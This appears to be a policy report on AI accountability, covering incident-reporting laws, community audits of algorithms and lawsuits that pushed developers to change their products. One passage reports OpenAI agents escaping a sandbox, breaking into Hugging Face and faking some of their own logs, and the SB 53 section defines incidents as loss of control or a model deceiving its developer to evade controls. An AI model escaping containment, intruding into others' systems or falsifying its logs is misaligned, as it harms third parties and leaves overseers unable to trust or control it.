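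| AI Incident Database | Nobody, but anyone may | None | The public |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers the widest range of harm. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. An authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days. But the developer decides whether its system probably caused the harm, and the authority does not have to publish the report. People who are harmed cannot file an Article 73 report, but they can complain to the same authority. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems, so developers may have little to report for now.

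California lets the public report, but only about a very narrow set of events. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" has to involve one of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property
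- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A tenant could not report an unfair screening score under this definition. The families suing OpenAI could report a death, but would have to argue that a chatbot's conversation with their child amounted to a loss of control.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the reports that developers send, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, and it does not have to reply to anyone. Members of the public file through a confidential portal, described on the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. If a developer fails to report, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

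The law did not lead to a report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. That reading is open to question, because the exclusion covers deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. The agents had faked some of their own logs, but OpenAI could have argued that this deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

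In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The same month, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

The public cannot yet tell how many reports California has received in 2026. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. The office must combine and anonymise the incidents in the summary, which will go to the governor and the legislature.

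New York's law takes effect on the same day. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so officials may be able to ask for more detail than California does. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law does not let people harmed by an unreported incident sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026. It requires developers to report to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency, Wilson Sonsini notes, so the official who can sue learns of incidents directly.

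Volunteers run the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone and publishes them after an editor checks them. It covers everyday harms such as wrongful arrests and fake nude images. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. Most entries rely on news reports, so the rise may partly reflect more news coverage of AI, and harms that journalists haven't heard of seldom appear. Xiao and colleagues found that few such incidents lead to any remedy, and a developer named in one of these databases has no duty to respond.

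### False reports, secrets and unread files

Companies worry that competitors, investors or angry customers will file false reports. In 2019 Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to investigate 500,000 Teslas over claims that they accelerated by themselves. Tesla pointed out that he was betting that its share price would fall. NHTSA took more than a year to conclude that drivers had been pressing the wrong pedal. The agency was right to check the cars despite his financial interest, but newspapers had reported the allegation long before it finished.

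SaferProducts.gov handles this risk fairly well. People who report must give the Commission their names and confirm that what they say is true, and the company's reply appears next to the accusation. A company can also sue, as a maker of baby carriers did in 2011 to keep the Commission from publishing a report that linked its product to an infant's death. The judge found the report misleading and blocked its publication, but he also let the company sue under a false name and sealed most of the case. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that this secrecy violated the public's right of access to the courts.

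Companies file false reports too. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. It later admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Officials could compare the report with video from the car. An outsider would need that kind of evidence to catch a similar omission by a chatbot developer.

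Developers also argue that reports could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Even the legislators who receive reports under SB 53 may see redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The security concern is a good reason to delay publishing how a model escaped until its developer has fixed the flaw, but it does not justify keeping every report secret. A mother who reports what a chatbot told her son does not reveal how the developer trained the chatbot. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, a company could withhold the exact name of a chemical if it justified its trade secret claim to the EPA, but it still had to publish a general description and the amount released.

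A better argument for confidentiality is that people report more when they do not fear punishment. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which now receives around 100,000 reports a year. But NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in searchable form, whereas California will publish only combined figures.

Reports are of little use if an agency lacks the staff to read them or the power to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, defends the law as a first step that produces evidence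 for later rules. It calls on California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That would help the government, but the people harmed would still see only an annual summary.

### What the AI laws leave out

California requires large frontier developers to let employees who work on safety report dangers anonymously within the company, and to update them every month on the investigation. Someone outside the company who tells the state about an injury gets no such updates.

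A legislature could copy the road-safety petition for AI. Anyone with evidence that an AI system is causing a pattern of harm could ask the regulator to investigate, and the regulator would have to decide within 120 days and publish its reasons. To prevent the regulator from ignoring good petitions, the law could let a judge review a refusal, perhaps with more deference to the regulator than the 1972 act allowed.

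The regulator would need staff to assess petitions. If people filed 2,000 a year and each took 40 hours, the work would occupy about 45 full-time employees. That estimate may be far too high. NHTSA receives tens of thousands of complaints a year, but the file number on Mr Clouse's petition, DP25-002, suggests it was only the second defect petition of 2025. Most people with a complaint do not have the time or evidence to write a petition.

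People harmed by AI would have more trouble getting evidence. Mr Clouse could point to a car door, but one rejection email proves little about hiring software. Connecticut's law will at least make employers name the tool. Applicants could then pool their results through a union or civil-rights group and petition together, much as the Center for Auto Safety did over the Jeeps.

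## Audits run with the people affected

Job applicants who want to petition a regulator over hiring software can get evidence from an audit, a systematic test of a system's results. Outsiders can often run an audit without the company's help. In a participatory audit, affected people help choose the questions, gather the evidence or use the results.

### How an outside audit works

An auditor starts with a claim that evidence could disprove, such as that the software passes women as often as men with the same qualifications. The claim that the software is fair is too vague to test.

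The auditor then has to see what goes into the system and what comes out. Companies seldom let outsiders read the code, so auditors often invent users or applications that differ in one respect, such as a name, and compare the results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes such an experiment, in which language models rated applications for teaching jobs. The ratings differed moderately depending on the race and gender an application implied.

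Auditors can also use real people's records. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, as the drivers who sued Uber and Ola did, and an auditor can combine many such copies. Volunteers can donate screenshots or pay records, or install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them. Donated records show what happened to real people, while invented users may not behave like real ones. However, invented users make it easier to isolate a cause, and people with a grievance are more likely to donate their records.

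Auditors can compare error rates between groups when the right answer is known in each case, as with software that identifies faces. Nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so audits of hiring software usually compare how often applicants from each group advance.

Finally, the auditor publishes the results, ideally with enough detail for others to repeat the test. Many auditors show them to the company first so it can point out mistakes.

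### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that treats it as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In an invented example, 350 people apply for a warehouse job, and 50 of them do not state their sex.

| | Applied | Passed by the software | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% |
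| Women | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| Not stated | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Dividing 34 by 40 gives an impact ratio of 0.85, so the software passes the test. But if the 50 were all women, 39 of 150 women got through, or 26 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.65. If they were all men, 85 of 250 men got through, or 34 per cent, and the ratio rises to 1. The records are therefore consistent with women being at a serious disadvantage or at no disadvantage.

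The rule comes from federal guidelines that the Trump administration is abandoning. In June 2026 the Justice Department called them unlawful, and the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its own version by January 2027, National Law Review reports. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the ban on unequal effects that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, and auditors can still calculate the ratio.

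### What affected people add

*Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes a nine-step method that the Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that audits algorithms, has for working with communities. The auditor and the community choose a system, study how it affects people, and map who builds it, uses it and bears its effects. They check what data they can legally get, find allies and design the test. Then they collect the data, analyse it and recommend changes. The method's designers advise deciding at the start what the community will do with the results, such as suing or campaigning, because that affects what evidence it needs.

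Community members can contribute at every step of an audit, but they probably matter most at the first step, because auditors working alone test only the problems they think of. Eticas audited RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons use to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend. Very little data on the system was public. Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, found people to interview and persuaded them to trust the auditors. The auditors spoke to inmates, prison staff and others who worked with the system, and tested RisCanvi's predictions statistically using substitute data.

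Inmates were among the people who knew least about RisCanvi, and staff said they did not understand it or feel able to contradict it. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* had reported in 2021 that staff overrode the score in only 3.2 per cent of cases. The statistical test cast doubt on the predictions, but it is weaker evidence than the interviews because it used substitute data. The interviews showed that human review was barely working as a safeguard, which a test of the software alone would not have revealed.

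Sometimes a community has data that nobody else does. To study whether ride-hailing apps serve Roma neighbourhoods in Spain worse than others, Eticas needed to know where those neighbourhoods were, but official records were poor. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma organisation, had mapped them over many years.

Ordinary users have also found faults that a company's experts missed. In September 2020 Twitter users noticed that the software cropping pictures for previews seemed to choose white faces over Black ones. They posted tall pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapped the two. Twitter had tested the software for bias before releasing it and found none. When its researchers tested it again, they found a 4 per cent difference in favour of white people and an 8 per cent difference in favour of women. These differences were smaller than the most widely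 shared examples suggested, but in 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most pictures automatically on phones.

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training half an hour to examine Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abusive comments. The participants found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention. For example, the tool missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

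Galdon-Clavell and colleagues object that such methods leave individual users to build a case they may lack the skills for, and exclude people with poor access to technology. Eticas offers the alternative, so it has an interest in this argument. A company with the same name, Eticas.ai, sells bias-testing software to employers, as it explains in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

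### Setting the agenda or answering questions

Participation can mean anything from running an audit to filling in a survey. Eticas ranks its methods by how much the community takes part. In some, members help design the experiments, while in others, such as automatically collecting results from a website, they only advise and observe. When Eticas audited Azul, an insurer's tool that priced life insurance from a scan of the customer's face, an organisation for people with Down's syndrome recruited volunteers to donate data. That was essential to the audit, but a smaller role than choosing what to investigate.

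In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery company, changed how it calculated its delivery workers' pay and did not publish the new formula. Willy Solis, a worker in Texas, started collecting his colleagues' pay records. Dana Calacci, a researcher at MIT, then built a tool that let workers send in their pay receipts by text message. More than 200 took part, and about 40 per cent of them were earning at least a tenth less than under the old formula. Shipt did not bring the old formula back. The workers had chosen the question and could use the answer as they liked, but they could not make the company respond.

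### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three companies' products for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* (2018) they used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, because the usual test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people. All three products misclassified less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. The companies' overall accuracy figures had hidden this gap.

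In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies from the first audit and added two more for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows how often each product got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong.

| Company | First audit, 2017 | Second audit, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
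| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is the best evidence that a public audit can change a product. All three companies covered by the first audit had released new versions within months, and those versions improved most for the group the audit had found they served worst. The two companies it had left out were still making about as many mistakes as the other three had made a year earlier.

One weakness of the comparison is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The three companies that were tested that year also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, and may have improved more on those than on others. IBM's own test of its new version had put the error rate for darker-skinned women at about 3.5 per cent, compared with the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found. Amazon disputed its result, saying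 Raji and Buolamwini had used its software incorrectly.

Better accuracy did not settle whether companies should sell the products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon barred American police from using its software. Amazon's ban was at first for a year and then indefinite, but the company kept selling the software to others. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract that included matching faces for the police. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender. The American government put Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on a trade blacklist in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, where fewer mistakes may have made matters worse for the people being watched.

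### New York's compulsory audits

The Gender Shades auditors chose which products to test and published what they found. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves most of those decisions to employers. They must hire an independent auditor every year but have to publish only a summary of the results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and for the notices that the law requires for applicants, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software's output outweighs every other factor, replaces human judgment or overrides it. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets this test, and an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one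 that has no such software. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish bias audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year. A published audit showing bias could help an applicant bring a discrimination suit, which can cost far more. Some auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

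Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, like the 50 in the warehouse example. The researchers calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question and had failed. On that extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the unidentified applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28 per cent.

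Some audits used invented data, including randomly generated scores, which do not show how the software treats real applicants. One auditor's reports stated whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found none in which a tool had failed.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that the measure required for scoring software can also underestimate bias. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview. The law also doesn't require tests for age or disability bias, which are central to the case against Workday.

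Applicants who suspected a breach could only complain to the city. When the state comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In their December 2025 review, the auditors said the agency's checks on employers were superficial partly because it had not consulted the city's technology office.

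The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff, though hiring software may not be among his priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

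New York City's law on audits of automated hiring tools produced evidence that nobody outside the companies had before, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. But applicants had no say in what the auditors tested. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would help outsiders spot missing audits, though the city would still need the power to check which employers use the tools.

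### Who is allowed to test

Many websites forbid fake accounts and automated data collection in their terms of service. Four American academics wanted to create fictitious job seekers to check recruitment sites for discrimination, but feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under that law. The website's owner can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

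AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded what Instagram showed them. The group ended the project in July 2021, saying that Facebook, Instagram's owner, had threatened it over the terms of service. Facebook denied planning to sue. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research into hateful posts. A judge dismissed the case the next year, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Even so, a small community organisation might not be able to afford to defend such a case.

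Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed researchers approved by a national regulator to request internal data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study risks to society as a whole. Non-profit groups can also request publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

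The right does not cover the software that employers, banks and welfare offices use. People affected by a platform also cannot request internal data themselves, so they need a university or similar body to take up their question.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers voluntarily promise not to sue or close the accounts of people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Companies can object that someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon could pose as a tester. The proposal partly addresses this by letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet testers in advance.

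Vetting suits academics better than it suits a community audit with 200 volunteers. A driver who tests a ride-hailing app from her own account could lose her income if the company closes that account. A law or promise that protects only recognised researchers would therefore leave out the people who risk the most by taking part.

### Participation as cover

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on involving residents in urban renewal, classed consultation as "tokenism" in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) because officials could hold meetings and run surveys without letting residents change anything. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of a similar problem, "participation-washing", in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). A company can invite people to comment on a system it has already decided to launch, then cite their involvement when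 others object. Pi and colleagues list strategic concessions and delay among the tactics that institutions use against people who challenge their AI systems.

In 2018 New York City's mayor set up a task force that included academics and advocates to recommend how the city should govern its automated systems. Members complained that officials would not tell them which systems the city used. The task force published its report in November 2019 without examining those systems, and some outside groups published a rival report.

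Consultation can be useful despite this criticism. The 17 people who examined Perspective found real faults even though they did not choose what to test. But a company that asks people to find faults benefits from their work whether or not it gives them any influence, and it can keep the findings to itself.

Before agreeing to help, a community group can ask the company to say in writing whether it could still cancel the launch, what data the group will see, and whether the group may publish the results without permission. If the company refuses all three, it is asking the group to test its product for free. Even good answers may not last. Twitter followed its cropping study with a public competition to find further bias in the software, but after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he laid off nearly all of the team that had run the competition.

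## What has made developers change their products

After the Gender Shades audit, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women's faces, and a second audit measured the improvement. The cause of a change is rarely this clear, because developers change their products constantly, often for several reasons at once. Companies also have a reason not to credit a lawsuit for a change, since doing so could give evidence to the next person who sues.

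### How to judge cause

Five kinds of evidence help to show whether a lawsuit, complaint or audit caused a change:

- The order of events matters. If engineers had started work before the suit, the suit can at most have hurried them.
- The company may have been under other pressure, such as new laws, bad publicity or a shortage of money.
- Companies usually credit their own values, so an admission that outsiders prompted a change counts for more than a denial.
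- Rivals that faced no such pressure may have made the same change, in which case a shift in the whole industry could explain it.
- An outsider may have tested whether the change works. Without a test, there may be little more than an announcement.

Comparing a sued developer with its rivals can also give a rough measure of a lawsuit's effect. Suppose a chatbot gave harmful answers to 50 per cent of a set of test questions before its developer was sued, and to 35 per cent afterwards. If a rival's chatbot went from 50 to 45 per cent over the same period, the comparison attributes about 10 of the 15 points to the suit. But a suit against one company also puts pressure on its rivals, so this method tends to underestimate the effect.

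### Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's death. The same day, the company announced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It must have prepared them earlier, possibly because it expected the suit. Over the next year it limited which characters teenagers could see, and added reports for parents and reminders of time spent. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* that these steps had lost the company much of its under-18 audience.

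They did not make the app safe. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a parents' campaign group, spent 50 hours on accounts registered to children and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. One character told a supposed child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. Adults posed as the children and the group wants stricter rules, so the figure does not show what an ordinary child would see. The company said only some of the conversations broke its rules, but it adjusted its filters.

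On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. About a tenth of its 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By then the company was under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and lawmakers. More families had sued six weeks earlier. The Federal Trade Commission had sent questions to seven chatbot companies in September, and the Texas attorney general had criticised chatbots that posed as therapists, according to Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots*. California had just passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

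The company attributed its decision to news reports and regulators' questions. Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. In Mashable's article *Character.AI* (2025), Anand denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the ban. He told TIME that its timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits, and cited research by OpenAI and Anthropic on chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

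His denial is weak evidence, because the company was still defending those suits. The families also did much to draw the regulators' interest. Garcia testified to Congress in September 2025. At the same hearing, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media testified that federal and state officials were already working to hold the industry to account. As evidence of the harm, Torney (2025) cited press coverage of Garcia's suit, the Raines' suit and one from Texas.

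Rivals' behaviour also suggests that pressure mattered. In July 2025 xAI, which no bereaved family had sued, launched a flirtatious anime companion in its Grok app. Reuters had embarrassed Meta by publishing internal guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta then announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. In January 2026, shortly before its trial in New Mexico, Meta suspended teenagers' access to those characters.

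Lawyers on both sides gave the litigation some credit for the ban. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the ban to voluntary film ratings, but expected other companies to respond to government inquiries and the outcry over the lawsuits. Both spoke to Bloomberg Government for *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain, another of the families' lawyers, objected that adults could still use the same manipulative product.

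The ban was easy to get around at first. In December 2025, reporters for the CBS News programme *60 Minutes* found they could reach the adult version by lying about their age. In a 2026 interview with themediabrain, Anand said that people now had to verify that they were adults before chatting. Nobody appears to have published a test of that claim.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The lawsuits therefore explain only part of the company's collapse, though they probably brought about its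 ban on teenage chats, with help from regulators.

### OpenAI

OpenAI moved much faster. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, it published plans for parental controls and said recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis were the reason for the timing. OpenAI released the controls on 29 September, less than five weeks later. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers think the teenager is at risk.

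OpenAI's statements and the short interval suggest that the suit, or at least the publicity around it, prompted the change. But OpenAI may already have been developing the controls, since five weeks is a short time to build them. Google had offered supervised Gemini accounts for children since that spring, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the Raines sued.

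In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17 with stronger protections around self-harm and sexual or romantic conversations (Slashdot, *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*, 2026). The cause of this change is hard to identify because Florida and dozens of families were suing the company while California's legislature was considering Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported.

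Two groups tested the result in the autumn. Common Sense Media found that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But it still talked like a friend, and its alerts to parents and support for teenagers in crisis did not work as intended, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense takes money from OpenAI, which if anything gives it a reason to be lenient.

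The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, partly met OpenAI's objection. It linked four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, in four countries, to parents' accounts and waited at least a day before starting. In mid-October it used each account to ask 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41 per cent) harmful. When researchers pressed for up to 20 minutes, the number rose to 98 (82 per cent). The British and Irish parents received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about self-harm, while the American and Canadian parents received none. Brinsa reports these details in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

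The same group had tested ChatGPT just before the Raines sued, and judged 53 per cent of 1,200 answers harmful (*Fake Friend*, 2025). The later figure of 41 per cent is lower but not strictly comparable, because the earlier test sent different questions through OpenAI's interface for software developers. The group also did not put the same questions to a rival's chatbot in both years. OpenAI rightly complained that the method is not applied consistently across AI products. A comparison with rivals would show how much of any improvement came from the pressure on OpenAI.

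For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. They typed messages such as "i am 7 years old" and then asked each chatbot to guess the user's age. After such plain statements, the chatbots were right 93 to 99 per cent of the time. None blocked the user, although all five companies' policies barred under-13s, except on Google's supervised accounts. ChatGPT did no better at this than Perplexity, which had drawn far less attention over young users. OpenAI had added the controls that parents and the press were demanding but had not yet enforced its own age limit.

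### Facebook's face recognition

Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photos in 2010. Illinois users sued in 2015 under the state's biometric privacy law. With millions of people in the class, the company risked damages of up to $35 billion. It agreed to pay $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2021. On 2 November that year, it announced that it would shut down the system and delete the face data of more than a billion people.

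The settlement had required much less. Facebook had to turn off face recognition for class members who had not opted in, and delete their data. It could have kept the feature for those who had opted in, more than a third of its daily users. Google faced a similar suit over Google Photos, settled for $100 million in 2022 and kept grouping photographs by face. So the Illinois law made face recognition expensive to run without consent, but did not force Facebook to abandon it.

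Other pressures help explain why Facebook went further. A 2019 Federal Trade Commission order required it to get users' clear consent for new uses of face recognition. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, published thousands of internal documents, and Facebook renamed itself Meta five days before the announcement. The company attributed the decision to public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The lawsuit was probably necessary, because it turned a popular feature into a multibillion-dollar risk, but the timing suggests Facebook also wanted good publicity.

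No outsider appears to have publicly verified that Facebook deleted the data. The company also kept DeepFace, the underlying software. In 2024 Meta started testing face matching again, to catch scam adverts that use celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to let its smart glasses identify people. The closure ended one use of face recognition but left Meta free to start others.

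### Paying without changing much

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million pirated books for a library it used in developing its models. Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. He then let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright holders as well. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work copied wilfully, so Anthropic risked owing more than $70 billion for the roughly 480,000 books covered. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

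The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model, or to ask authors before training on their books in future. Anthropic had also changed its source of books before anyone sued. In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, and it went on to buy and scan millions of printed books. In the week of the settlement, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so the payment was less than 1 per cent of the company's value.

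The authors received real compensation, and other developers now know how much a pirated library can cost them. But the judge had found nothing wrong with the training itself, which many authors objected to most. A settlement can usually make a company change only the practices it might lose a lawsuit over.

### Withdrawing a service

Public bodies have withdrawn systems much faster than Facebook did. After the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. The algorithm lowered about 39 per cent of A-level grades. Pupils got their results on 13 August and marched in London, and some began legal action. On 17 August the government restored the teachers' grades. Scotland had reversed a similar decision the week before, which made it harder for England to keep the adjusted grades.

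The pupils had advantages that rejected job applicants lack. They all learned the outcome on the same morning, they knew an algorithm was responsible, and many could find out what their teachers had predicted.

Ten days before the reversal over grades, the Home Office stopped using software that rated visa applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality. A migrants' rights charity and the legal campaign group Foxglove had challenged it in court. The Home Office withdrew it before the hearing and promised to redesign the process, so no judge ruled on whether the software was discriminatory.

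A company may also leave a market for financial reasons. Three weeks after a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California suspended the company's permits. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept expanding, which suggests that the accident and Cruise's false report about it hurt the company more than any general turn against driverless cars did.

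### The mechanisms compared

The table gives one of the best-documented changes for each mechanism. Each time is measured from the first suit, complaint or publication to the change or the order requiring it.

| Mechanism | Case | Trigger | Change | Time | Other explanations | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen suit | Laidlaw | Suit, 1992 | Mercury violations stopped | 2½ years | Settlement with the state | Only the company's own reports |
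| Product liability | Character.AI | Garcia's suit, 2024 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | 13 months | Regulators, bills, press | Reporters got round it |
| Biometric privacy law | Facebook | Suit, 2015 | Face recognition closed | 6½ years | Federal order, bad publicity | None known |
| Class action | SafeRent | Suit, 2022 | No unvalidated scores for voucher holders | 2½ years | Few | None known |
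| State attorneys general | Meta | Suits, 2023 | Time limits for teenagers | Nearly 3 years | Jury verdicts, families' suits | Auditor agreed, reports probably secret |
| Representative action | Snap | Suit, 2024 | Court barred advertising use of chats under its old notice | Over 2 years | Few | Too early |
| Ombudsman | Svea Ekonomi | Complaint, 2015 | Tribunal banned its scoring method | 3 years | Few | None known |
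| Reporting right | Jeep fuel tanks | Petition, 2009 | Recall of 1.6 million cars | Nearly 4 years | Fatal crashes, lawsuits | Regulator only |
| Public audit | Gender Shades | Audit, 2017 | Fewer errors on darker-skinned women | About a year | General progress | Second audit |

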